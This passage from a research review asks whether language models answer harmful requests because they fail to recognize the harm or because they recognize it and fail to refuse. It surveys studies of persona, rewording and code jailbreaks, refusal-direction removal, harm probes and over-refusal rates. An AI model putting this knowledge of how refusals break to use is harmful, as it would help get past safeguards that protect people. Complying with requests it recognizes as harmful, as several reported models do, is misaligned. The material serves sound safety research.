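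They also added a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's input) telling models to consider the potential harm of the combined information. Averaged over the inferred versions, the safety ratio rose from 68% to 97% in GPT-oss-20b, from 20% to 76% in GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 99% in GPT-5.2. The models could evidently judge the harm in many cases where they had not been doing so. A greater general tendency to refuse could produce the same result, and over-refusal rose from 4.7% to 11.7% in GPT-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% in GPT-5.2. But it fell from 3.3% to 1.7% in GPT-4.1, so that explanation is unlikely for that model.

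Training a smaller model to refuse more often did not close the gap. Fu and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and two versions to which other researchers had given extra safety training. Both versions had a safety ratio of 100% on stated requests but only 82% and 55% on inferred ones, up from 34% in the original. Over-refusal rose from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%, respectively. If the original model's only problem had been a weak tendency to refuse, such a large increase in refusals should have helped more with inferred harm.

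### Harm that depends on purpose or person

In those tests, the context contained everything needed to identify the objective. Other requests are harmful only for certain purposes or certain people. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) describes a test that keeps the underlying task the same but makes the user's intent benign, ambiguous or malicious. Current models struggled to adjust how much they helped as the intent changed. They were safer when they turned an ambiguous request into a safer task than when they gave general information about the original task. These results describe only the models' replies, so they don't show whether the models misread the intent or read it correctly and helped too much.

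The person asking can matter as much as the purpose. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) gives two examples of advice that scored 5 out of 7 for safety when evaluated without the user's circumstances and 2 to 3 when evaluated with them. Without that information, a model cannot recognize the harm, however capable it is. Better recognition would then require asking the user for more information.

Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, measured understanding of intent and harm separately from refusal. They gave models 2,902 harmful queries, each spoken over a short first-person video, as if the user were wearing smart glasses. In separate prompts, they asked the models what the user intended to do and whether it could cause harm, and if so to whom, how and with what result. They counted a request as understood only if the model identified the intended action and scored at least 3 out of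 5 on the harm questions. They could then estimate the share of unsafe answers given without understanding the request.

| Model | Requests understood | Requests answered unsafely | Unsafe answers without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 | 14% | 74% | 87% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 20% | 66% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 31% | 87% | 72% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 40% | 67% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 47% | 77% | 57% |
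| Gemma 4 E4B | 48% | 54% | 67% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 51% | 77% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 58% | 38% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 83% | 16% | 38% |

In all seven open models, most unsafe answers were comprehension failures, while in the two closed models, Gemini 3 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2, most were execution failures. This is consistent with execution failures becoming a larger share of the total as recognition improves. The comprehension view therefore fits the weaker models here better than the stronger ones.

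The measure of understanding can underestimate how well a model recognizes harm. A model might recognize that a request is dangerous but fail the test because it names the wrong victim or mishears the query. VITA-1.5 and Baichuan-Omni-1.5 often got the intended action wrong, so some of their failures may have more to do with speech or video than with harm. The measure can also overestimate recognition, because asking a model about harm, as in the test by Ding and colleagues, may make it seem better at recognizing harm than it is when it simply answers a request.

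Overall, models were worst at understanding requests that endangered the user, which they often judged harmless. Gemini 3 Flash understood 47% of these requests, compared with 84% of requests that endangered someone else in view. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat a risk to the user as a personal choice. If so, these models understand what will happen but apply a different standard of harm than the researchers did, and more information about the situation would not change their answers.

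Poor understanding can also make a model look safe. The audit in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* found that only 40.0% of non-harmful Chinese and Hindi answers were genuine refusals. The paper also tested whether models could summarize the goal of a harmful request. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters did so for 99.2% of English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. In these four languages, the share of harmful answers changed little for requests the models understood, but fell from 63.8% to 53.7% for those they did not. It was still over half, perhaps because the models had retrieved an English web page that directly assisted with the harmful task, and a model can pass on such material without being able to say what the user wanted.

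### The reply that a capable model can see the harm

Defenders of the execution view can reply that a model able to combine scattered facts into a working procedure should also be able to tell what the procedure is for, and so see the harm. The results of Fu and colleagues partly support this, since a single system-prompt instruction restored much of the missing safety.

Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) provide further support in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*. They tested eight models on 1,080 requests for help with research misconduct, such as fabricating data, written at four levels of openness. They gave each model the request and separately asked it whether fulfilling the request would be misconduct.

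| How openly the request presents the misconduct | Identified as misconduct | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 98% | 85% |
| Most covert | 91% | 33% |

Disguising the misconduct thus reduced refusal far more than it reduced recognition. When models identified the most covert requests as misconduct, they still complied with 66% of them. Across all levels of openness, compliance with requests identified as misconduct ranged from 5.9% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 72.5% in GPT-4o.

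These recognition rates are probably somewhat inflated, because the models also labeled about a quarter of legitimate research requests as misconduct. Some of their correct answers may therefore reflect a tendency to say yes when asked about wrongdoing. But saying yes about a quarter of the time could not by itself produce a recognition rate of 91%.

The more serious difficulty is again the use of a separate prompt. As Meguimtsop and Acuna acknowledge, it does not establish what a model encodes while it writes its response. A model can also have the information needed to recognize harm without recognizing it, just as a person can follow every step of a set of instructions without asking what they are for, but would see the problem at once if someone asked.

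Their other experiments fit this possibility. When they reworded instructions as questions about whether the action was acceptable, refusal rose from 52% to 88%. Telling models to assess a request before responding raised refusal of misconduct requests from 58% to 87%, while refusal of legitimate requests rose only from 2% to 6%. On the comprehension view, these changes prompted a judgment that the models would otherwise have skipped, whereas on the execution view, the models had already recognized the misconduct and the new wording made them more likely to refuse. Refusal rates alone cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict the same increase.

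## The view that failures are of both kinds

A model may fail to recognize harm in some requests and fail to act on harm it does recognize in others. If so, training only recognition or only refusal could leave many failures in place. The model's recognition of harm can also change as it writes, so a single reply may involve both kinds of failure.

### Three classes of jailbreak

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined three types of successful jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B: prompts that give the model a persona, reword the request, or present it as code. They measured how far each type of prompt lay along the harmfulness and refusal directions, and made similar measurements on the replies. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

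| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal at the end of the request | Refusal signal just before the reply | Harmfulness signal during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewording | Negative | High | High |
| Code | Low | Low | Moderate |

The failures on persona prompts look like failures to act on harm, since the model detected the harm but its refusal signal was weak. With the code prompts, the model looks to have missed the harm, since these prompts were close to harmless requests on both the harm and refusal measures.

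The results for the reworded prompts are harder to interpret. These prompts produced an even lower harmfulness signal than ordinary harmless requests did, which suggests a comprehension failure. But they also produced a high refusal signal, and the model answered anyway. This fits poorly with Chua and colleagues' summary of their results, which says that successful jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal before the reply begins. As with the models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned, a refusal signal just before the reply did not guarantee a refusal.

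The results for Qwen2.5 were less clear. Code prompts again resembled harmless ones, but at the plotted layer, persona and reworded prompts both had moderate to high scores on both directions. In a separate analysis across all layers, reworded prompts had a negative harmfulness score, as in Llama. The scores are averages for each type of jailbreak, so prompts of the same type may have succeeded for different reasons.

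### Recognition during the reply

To measure recognition during the reply, Chua and colleagues needed harmful replies, which the models would normally refuse to write. They got these replies by removing the refusal direction while the model ran. They then averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply and used the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless replies as a second harmfulness direction.

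When persona and reworded prompts succeeded, the model's activations during the reply lay far along this direction. For the reworded prompts, the model had apparently not recognized the harm in the request but did recognize it in its own output. The refusal signal was also strong during these replies, yet the model continued. The researchers conclude that the signal came too late, because the model had already committed to answering, and cite earlier work showing that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. They did not test this explanation by making the signal appear earlier in the same replies.

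There are three reasons for caution about how much recognition these measurements show:

- The second harmfulness direction compares replies on dangerous subjects with replies on ordinary ones, such as books about Roman history. It may partly track the subject of the text and not a judgment that the text is harmful.
- The researchers measured each type of jailbreak at the token where its signal peaked. This favors finding a strong signal and does not show how early in the reply it appeared.
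- In Qwen2.5, the harmfulness direction for replies had a cosine similarity of only 0.31 with the one for requests, but 0.69 with the refusal direction for replies. The corresponding similarity between harmfulness and refusal in Llama's replies was 0.27. In Qwen2.5, the two signals during the reply are therefore hard to tell apart.

If recognition does return during the reply, the case does not fit neatly into one of the four cells, which treat recognition as either present or absent. Both failures are defined in relation to the request, so a reworded prompt of this kind produces a comprehension failure, which explains why the model began to answer. But when the model recognizes the harm in its own output and keeps writing, it also fails to act on what it has recognized, and this second failure explains why it did not stop.

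The two failures also have different remedies. A model that better recognized harmful requests could avoid starting a harmful reply, but one that recognizes the harm only later would have to stop partway through a reply that may already contain harmful text. Chua and colleagues used this analysis to develop HARC, a training method that tries to link harmfulness to refusal at both points.

Neither link would help if the model detected no harm in the request or its own reply. The researchers describe such a model as "genuinely deceived" and leave the problem for future work. Their code prompts come closest to this case, but the signal during the reply was still stronger than for harmless text.

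### Counting unrecognized requests

Averages for a type of jailbreak do not show in how many failures the model recognized the harm. Zhao and colleagues provide a rough count in their test of Latent Guard, a detector that averages a model's own harmfulness score over all layers and classifies a request as harmful if the average is above zero. The table shows how often the detector classified requests as harmful when the model had failed to refuse them.

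| Requests that the model failed to refuse | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests without a jailbreak | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Jailbreaks using persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Jailbreaks using prompt templates | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Jailbreaks using adversarial suffixes | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |

If a score above zero counts as recognizing harm, then on requests without a jailbreak, comprehension failures made up about 6% of failures in Llama 2, compared with 41% in Llama 3 and 45% in Qwen2, the two newer models. Execution failures were the majority in all three.

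The kind of failure seems to depend on the combination of model and jailbreak. Persuasion caused mostly comprehension failures in Llama 2 but mostly execution failures in the other two models. Templates caused only execution failures in both Llama models, but almost half of the failures they caused in Qwen2 were comprehension failures. These figures can't be used to rank the models by how well they recognize harm, because each model failed on a different set of requests.

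The division between comprehension and execution failures also depends on an arbitrary threshold. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that harmful and harmless requests probably overlap and that a threshold other than zero might fit the models better. A lower threshold would turn some comprehension failures into execution failures, but it would also classify more harmless requests as harmful. Even at zero, among the harmless requests that each model had refused, the detector classified 21.5% as harmful for Llama 3, 8.4% for Qwen2 and none for Llama 2.

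The detector's results also depend on its reference examples. The researchers included some harmful requests that the model had answered when they calculated the harmful average. This improved accuracy, so a detector based only on refused requests would probably have found less recognition. But the detector uses one harmful average for all subjects, even though harmfulness directions vary by subject, so it could miss a signal specific to one kind of harm. It can also fail on requests unlike its reference examples.

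Some of the requests may have been borderline. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe content, identified only 45.5% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had answered without a jailbreak, 37.3% of those Llama 3 had answered, and 59.4% of those Qwen2 had answered. Llama Guard also makes mistakes, as it caught at most 17.8% of the persuasion jailbreaks. Still, given its low scores on requests without a jailbreak, some supposed comprehension failures may be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

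All these figures describe only whether models recognized harm in the request. If recognition often returns during the reply, fewer failures would go unrecognized throughout. For example, if it returned in three quarters of Llama 3's unrecognized cases, the share never recognized would fall from 41% to about 10%. The same replies could then support either the comprehension view or the execution view, depending on when researchers measured recognition.

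### Perception and decision scores

Weng and colleagues measured both steps for each prompt before the reply began. Their perception score, P, comes from the linear probes that they trained on attention updates:

P = average over selected layers of (s − μ) / σ

Here s is the probe's output for the prompt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its outputs on the training examples. The decision score, D, is the average refusal writing (the push toward refusal) by the feed-forward modules in another set of selected layers.

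In the three models that they plotted, ordinary harmless requests had low values of both scores, and harmful requests that the model refused had high values of both. Jailbreaks varied:

- Prompts that disguised the request had the lowest perception scores and fairly low decision scores. They also had the highest attack success rate.
- Two kinds of automatically written prompts kept more of the perception score but had weak decision scores, and they also succeeded often.
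- Adversarial suffixes left the decision score close to that of refused harmful requests, and they succeeded less often.

This supports the idea that different jailbreaks act on different steps. But Chua and colleagues also used one of the automatic methods for their reworded prompts, and the two studies' results for it are nearly opposite. Weng and colleagues found that some recognition remained and refusal writing was weak, while Chua and colleagues found a negative harmfulness signal and a strong refusal signal in Llama. Both sets of results may be accurate, because the studies measured different quantities at different tokens, but it remains unclear which step this method disrupts.

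Weng and colleagues then tested whether the two scores were useful together. For eight models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, they trained a classifier to predict from the scores whether the model would answer or refuse, and whether the request was harmful. The classifier used the separate values from each selected layer, which hold more information than the averages P and D. Depending on the prediction, they added a reminder to be safe, a reminder to be helpful, both reminders or neither.

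| Method | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Ordinary harmless requests refused | Previously over-refused requests refused | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 61.6% |
| Safety reminder on every request | 30.5% | 2.9% | 85.2% | 39.5% |
| Reminders chosen from perception alone | 39.9% | 0.0% | 74.3% | 38.1% |
| Reminders chosen from decision alone | 37.2% | 0.3% | 67.5% | 35.0% |
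| Reminders chosen from both | 35.2% | 0.1% | 55.7% | 30.3% |

The researchers chose jailbreaks that had already succeeded and, for one of the two harmless groups, requests that the model had already refused, so the 61.6% is not the models' usual error rate. The test measures how well reminders correct known mistakes, not how common those mistakes are.

Error was lower with both scores than with either alone, which suggests that the perception and decision scores carry different information. Part of the advantage may come from having more inputs, since the combined classifier used values from both sets of layers. When the researchers reduced each score to a single number, average error was 43.0% with perception, 41.4% with decision and 39.3% with both, so the combined version still did best, but by a smaller margin.

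It is also hard to tell which kind of error the perception score helps to correct, because the result depended on how many values were used. With the full set of values, adding perception to decision reduced refusals of previously over-refused requests by 12 percentage points and successful jailbreaks by only 2. With one number per score, it reduced those refusals by less than half a point and successful jailbreaks by 5 points.

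The test also cannot show that harmful answers have two causes. Suppose every successful jailbreak were an execution failure. Jailbreaks would then have high perception scores and low decision scores, while ordinary harmless requests would score low on both. The decision score alone could not tell these two groups apart, so adding the perception score would still help. The execution view therefore predicts the same advantage from using both scores.

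The result is harder to reconcile with the view that failures come only from not recognizing harm. If the model recognized no harm in any successful jailbreak, jailbreaks and harmless requests should both have low perception and decision scores, and the classifier would have little basis for telling them apart. However, the classifier was trained on the same types of jailbreak, though never on the same underlying requests, so it may have learned to identify features of those types that are unrelated to recognizing harm.

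### Recognition as a matter of degree

So far, the both-kinds view has treated each failure as belonging to one cell or the other. A stronger version holds that recognition is a matter of degree, and that a weak harm signal and a weak tendency to act on it can combine to produce a failure. Let c be the strength of the model's harm signal and g the strength with which later layers turn that signal into refusal. Suppose the model refuses when

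g × c > 0.6

Suppose a model refuses when the product of two values, one for recognizing harm and one for acting on it, is high enough. For an openly harmful request, both values are 1 and the model refuses. If a jailbreak lowers each to 0.7, the product falls to 0.49 and the model answers. Restoring either value to 1 would raise the product to 0.7, and the model would refuse again. Because the failure depended on both reductions, calling it purely a comprehension failure or purely an execution failure would be arbitrary.

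The two values can also compensate for each other. Raising g to 1.3 would make the model refuse requests with a weaker harm signal, but also a harmless request with a c of 0.5, because 1.3 × 0.5 is 0.65. Developers who strengthen the second step to make up for weak recognition may therefore make the model refuse more harmless requests.

The formula is only an illustration, but some of the evidence fits the idea of graded recognition. Weng and colleagues found that harmless requests that models refused had higher perception scores than similar ones they answered, but lower scores than openly harmful requests. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal in replies to code prompts lay between the levels for harmless and openly harmful requests. Any threshold that divides such values into "recognized" and "not recognized" will separate some similar cases.

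Defenders of either single-cause view can reply that even if both kinds of failure occur, their proportions matter for training. Researchers could take a set of harmful requests that a model failed to refuse, strengthen its recognition of harm, and count how many it then refuses. They could separately strengthen the step from recognition to refusal and count again. Suppose that, of 100 failures, 40 would become refusals after either change, 35 only after the second, 15 only after the first, and 10 only after both together. Strengthening the step to refusal would then prevent 75 failures, and strengthening recognition would prevent 55. These figures add up to more than 100 because 40 failures count toward both, but the first change would still be less useful than the second.

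A result of that kind would support the execution view for the requests and model tested, even if many individual failures had no single cause. It might not apply to other requests or models. In the Latent Guard results, the share of failures in which the model did not recognize the harm ranged from none for templates to 58% for persuasion, both in Llama 2.

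## What it shows when harmful and benign requests can be separated inside a model

The execution view depends heavily on probes and directions that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If a high probe score means the model recognized the harm, many of the failures described so far are execution failures. But a probe can score well for other reasons, so a high score could support any of three claims, each of which needs its own control.

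| Claim | What else could explain a high score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Readable: a probe can tell the two kinds of request apart | The probe has memorized its training examples | Random labels, and requests the probe was not trained on |
| Represented: the model encodes the difference as harm | The probe detects topics or words that often accompany harm | Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, and a classifier that uses only the text |
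| Used: the information affects what the model does | Later layers ignore it | Adding or removing the direction to see what changes |

### Readable, represented and used

A probe may memorize its training examples because activations contain so many numbers. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 for each token, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can almost always separate 400 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control in which researchers train the probe on words with random labels. If the probe learns these about as well as the real labels, its accuracy on the real ones is little evidence about the model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), more flexible probes make the problem worse because they can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

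Even a probe that works on new requests may be detecting only differences in vocabulary. Many experiments compare harmful requests from AdvBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a classifier based only on word frequencies separated these two sets with an AUROC of 0.992.

Even if a probe reads the intended concept, the model may not use what the probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They broke the activations into many simpler features and removed some of them. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random features changed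 1%. The probe's weights were a poor guide to which features affected the model's outputs.

A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that altering certain activations in a vision model changed how many objects it counted, even though probes could read little about the count from those activations. A low probe score therefore does not prove that a model failed to recognize harm.

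If a model uses its harm signal to decide whether to refuse, the signal should also predict which harmful requests it refuses. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that the harm score only weakly predicted refusal across 70 harmful prompts (AUROC 0.63 to 0.72). The relationship could be weak because models often recognize harm without refusing, as the execution view holds, or because the score measures recognition poorly.

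### Separability before safety training

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tested whether a model still separates harmful from benign requests internally after it stops refusing the harmful ones. The researchers trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the model on harmful examples until it refused almost no harmful requests. They applied the probe to the fine-tuned model without retraining the probe. Across 24 cases, which differed in the layer and the amount of fine-tuning, the probe's AUROC stayed between 0.892 and 0.997.

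This result may be weaker support for the execution view than it looks, because the probe was tested on the same 400 prompts it had been trained on, and memorization could have raised its scores. In a separate check that used different prompts for training and testing, the AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for a text-only classifier.

The damage also shifted the probe's scores without greatly changing their order. Across six models, its original threshold classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 cases, where guessing would give 50%. In some cases it did no better than labeling every request harmless. But Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning left harmfulness scores almost unchanged. The difference may come from where each group measured. *Refusal Localizes* used the final token before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect refusal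 more than harmfulness, so part of the shift may be the loss of refusal.

The comparison with base models raises a different problem. Probes trained on base models had an AUROC only 0.026 to 0.043 lower than those trained on the safety-trained versions at the same layers. However, AUROC compresses differences near 1. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a formula that converts it into a distance:

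d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and d is the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores, measured in standard deviations. The formula assumes that both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread. At layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, d is about 2.2 for the base model (AUROC 0.944) and about 2.7 for the instruct model (AUROC 0.972). For the text-only classifier (AUROC 0.834 to 0.846), d is about 1.4. By this measure, the base model already had 83% of the instruct model's separation, and word frequencies alone were enough for about half of the instruct model's separation.

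Tsatsos tested four pairs of base and instruct models, one of them also Llama 3.1 8B, and found that probes trained on the base models worked about as well on the instruct versions without retraining. AUROC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027. Weng and colleagues also reported that later training had a small effect on probe scores.

The separation between harmful and benign requests is weak evidence that a model understands a safety policy if most of it exists before safety training. A policy is a developer's decision about which requests to refuse, and the model learns it during safety training. A base model can learn to distinguish malware from gardening without that training, because the two subjects lead to different text. A probe would therefore find much the same separation whether safety training had taught the policy well, badly or not at all.

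None of this rules out that a model recognizes harm. It can learn to do so in pretraining, and according to the execution view it does. But this weakens the stronger claim that a model knew what its policy required and violated it. It also does not settle whether a base model separates requests by harm or only by subjects that are often harmful.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) partly supports the execution view, that models recognize harm but fail to act on it. It grouped the activations for 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts into regions in Gemma and Llama models. The base models separated some harmful prompts by topic, though not cleanly, and the tuned models separated them better. The tuned models still failed to refuse some prompts in regions that contained only harmful prompts, which the paper attributes to a failure after the model has represented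 the harm. When activations were moved from harmful regions toward harmless ones, Gemma gave substantive answers to 28 of 32 harmful prompts and Llama to 29 of 32, so the models seem to use whatever distinguishes these regions.

It is less clear that harm distinguishes the two kinds of request. All the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, and the activations came from the final token, where they may reflect refusal. The paper did test whether wording could explain the result, and grouping prompts by word frequency put only 27% of the harmful ones in wholly harmful groups. But that method did not use labels, and a classifier trained with labels can separate AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly using word frequencies.

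### Scores on harder data

The most direct way to test whether a probe detects harm or topic is to hold the topic fixed. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, assembled 450 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair cover the same topic in a similar form, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. One might ask for help deploying malware, and the other for help analyzing it during an authorized investigation.

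Schwarz calculated a harmful-minus-harmless direction for each of five models from AdvBench and Alpaca requests and set a threshold meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests. He then applied the same direction and threshold, unchanged, to the pairs. The table compares a general test, which used other AdvBench requests and harmless requests from XSTest, with the main group of 70 pairs.

| Model | AUROC, general test | AUROC, same-topic pairs | Harmless requests in the pairs flagged as harmful |
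|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 69% |

Other developers had altered the Llama and smaller Qwen models to refuse less, but the unaltered models showed the same drop. Researchers who used such a threshold to decide whether a model had recognized harm would conclude that it had done so in most of the legitimate requests too.

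The directions did pick up something besides topic. Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher than the harmless one 83% to 93% of the time. One explanation is that the score combines the danger of the topic with the harmfulness of the requested action. Requests in a pair share a topic, so the action determines which scores higher. Across pairs, however, a harmless request about malware can score higher than a harmful request about a less alarming subject, and no single threshold separates harmful from harmless requests well.

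Schwarz also trained probes on the pairs in three of the models. These reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, so the models' activations could be used to tell the harmful requests from the benign ones. The earlier direction failed to separate them because it came from data in which harm was correlated with topic. But text-only classifiers trained on the pairs reached about 0.95, and the activation probes did not reliably outperform them. Even carefully matched requests can therefore differ enough in wording that a high probe score does not establish that the model represents harm.

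How well Tsatsos's probes separated harmful from harmless requests depended on the test set. XSTest contains both harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and harmful requests with the same words. On this set, probes trained on four base models reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, so the models evidently represented more than vocabulary. On OR-Bench, another set with harmless requests that sound harmful, the same probes reached only 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for text. They flagged 29% to 42% of those harmless requests but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so they were partly detecting whether a request sounded harmful.

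Other kinds of detector lose accuracy too. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained classifiers on the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items flagged. F1 was 99.1% on the plain requests in the WildJailbreak dataset, excluding its jailbreaks, but 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0.

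Some of that difference comes from the datasets. BeaverTails labels describe whether an answer is harmful, not whether the question is, and even GPT-4 scored only 86.1% on the dataset. Khatri and colleagues conclude that safety information is linearly separable in the model, but their classifier was a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters. A network of that size can learn distinctions that a linear probe could not detect, so its success does not show that the information is linearly separable.

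Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, found a larger drop with a different signal. Their harm score measured how consistently a model's uncertainty about the next word rose or fell over the course of a prompt. With ordinary harmless prompts, the average AUROC was 0.941 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and 0.759 in Gemma 7B. When the harmless prompts covered sensitive topics in a style close to that of harmful requests, the averages fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436, respectively. Values below 0.5 mean that the harmless prompts tended to score as more harmful than the harmful ones. They conclude that the score captures how a prompt is put together, not whether it is harmful.

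Similarly, *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets, and concluded that the probes had learned superficial patterns. These drops weaken the evidence that the models recognize harm, but they are not evidence that the models fail to recognize it. A probe can fail on new data because it learned the wrong distinction in training, even if the model's activations contain the right one, as Schwarz's retrained probes suggest.

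### Asking the model

Asking a model about a request avoids some of these problems, since the model has to make the judgment itself. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse a request, how confident they were, and how harmful it was on a scale of 1 to 5. He then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation and compared each model's prediction with what it did. The test used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each in three wordings.

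Gondil reports accuracy along with a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of refusals that the model predicted, F is the share of answered requests for which it predicted a refusal, and z is the inverse normal function Φ⁻¹. Always predicting refusal raises both H and F, so it does not increase d′.

| Model | Correct predictions | d′ | Tendency in its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
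| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | Slightly toward answering |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | Toward refusing |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | Slightly toward answering |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | Strongly toward refusing |

Llama distinguished the two outcomes about as well as the Claude models but predicted refusal far too often, which lowered its accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% in all four models on requests that the model refused in some wordings and answered in others. Much of that drop may be unavoidable, because if a model refuses two of a request's three wordings, a prediction that ignores wording can be right at most 67% of the time.

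In 60 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that it would refuse a request and then answered it. It made the opposite error only 3 times. Its error rate was 20.7% on requests that Gondil labeled "likely harmful" and 9.0% on borderline ones. He suggests that models recognize the likely harmful requests as harmful but need a stronger signal to refuse them than their predictions imply. This resembles an execution failure, although he classified replies by whether the model complied and did not check whether the answers were harmful. GPT-5.2 did not show the same imbalance. It answered after predicting a refusal 45 times and made the opposite error 55 times.

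Predicting a refusal is also different from recognizing harm. A model could recognize that a request is harmful and correctly predict that it will answer anyway. Gondil would count this prediction as a success, even though answering would be an execution failure. The 1-to-5 harm rating is closer to a measure of recognition, but he used it mainly to study prediction errors. High accuracy on this test shows that models can predict their own behavior well when asked, but it does not show what they recognized in the requests they went on to answer.

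### A measure that both sides could accept

Supporters of the execution view need more than a high AUROC on AdvBench and Alpaca to show that a model recognizes harm. A convincing probe would have to separate harmful from harmless requests on the same topic better than a text-only classifier does, including on topics absent from the probe's training data. It would have to use activations from the request itself, because those just before the reply may reflect refusal. Researchers should also set the probe's threshold in advance, using harmless requests on the same topics, because a threshold chosen afterward can cause comprehension failures to be counted as execution failures.

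Supporters of the comprehension view should accept a positive result from such a probe even if the model's reasoning never mentions harm. They can reasonably ask for evidence that the model uses the signal, but they can't require that the signal lead to a refusal. That requirement would rule out execution failures by definition, because any model that answered a harmful request would count as not having recognized the harm. A fairer test is whether changing the signal changes the model's judgment of the request, as in the reply-inversion test by Zhao and colleagues.

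A correct answer to a separate question about harm should count only as evidence that the model can recognize the harm when asked. But questions and probes tend to go wrong in different ways, so researchers could combine them to estimate a range for how many failures come from not recognizing harm and how many from not acting on it. Suppose that, of 100 harmful answers, both measures indicate recognition in 55 cases, neither does in 15, and they disagree in 30. If the measures are right whenever they agree, between 55 and 85 of the answers are execution failures. Researchers could then examine the 30 disputed cases more closely, for example by steering.

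## How recognition and failure change with model size

The argument from model size is that larger models recognize harm more reliably, so their remaining failures come from not acting on that recognition. Testing this inference requires measuring both recognition and behavior on the same requests, but most experiments that compare model sizes measure only one of them.

### Recognition

A model's width is the number of values in each activation vector, and it usually grows with the number of parameters. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* found clearer separation in wider models, but it tested emotion instead of harm because the narrowest models had no safety-trained versions.

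In plots of activations from four models released in 2024 or earlier (Qwen 0.5B, GPT-XL, Qwen 7B and Llama 2 7B), positive and negative prompts did not separate at the third layer in any model. At the last layer, they separated clearly only in the two 7B models. Linear probes tested on new emotions were clearly more accurate in models whose activation vectors had more than about 2,000 values.

Even if harm behaves like emotion, the experiment gives the premise only limited support. The models came from different families, so they differed in more than width. The improvement also appears at a width of 2,000 to 3,000 values, which models with 7 or 8 billion parameters already exceed. The claim about remaining failures concerns much larger models, and the experiment does not show whether recognition keeps improving beyond that width.

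Width also affects how well the probe can fit its training data. Under a simplifying assumption about the activations, the paper shows that a linear classifier's ability to fit arbitrary labels has an upper bound proportional to √(D/N), where D is the width and N is the number of training examples. Quadrupling the width while using the same examples doubles this bound. A wider model can therefore look more separable on the training data, but the paper avoids this problem by reporting accuracy on new examples.

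Based on its results, the paper warns that if a wider model represents safety more cleanly as a single direction, someone who can edit its activations can remove that direction more easily. Scale could then improve recognition but also make execution failures easier to cause in models whose internals are open.

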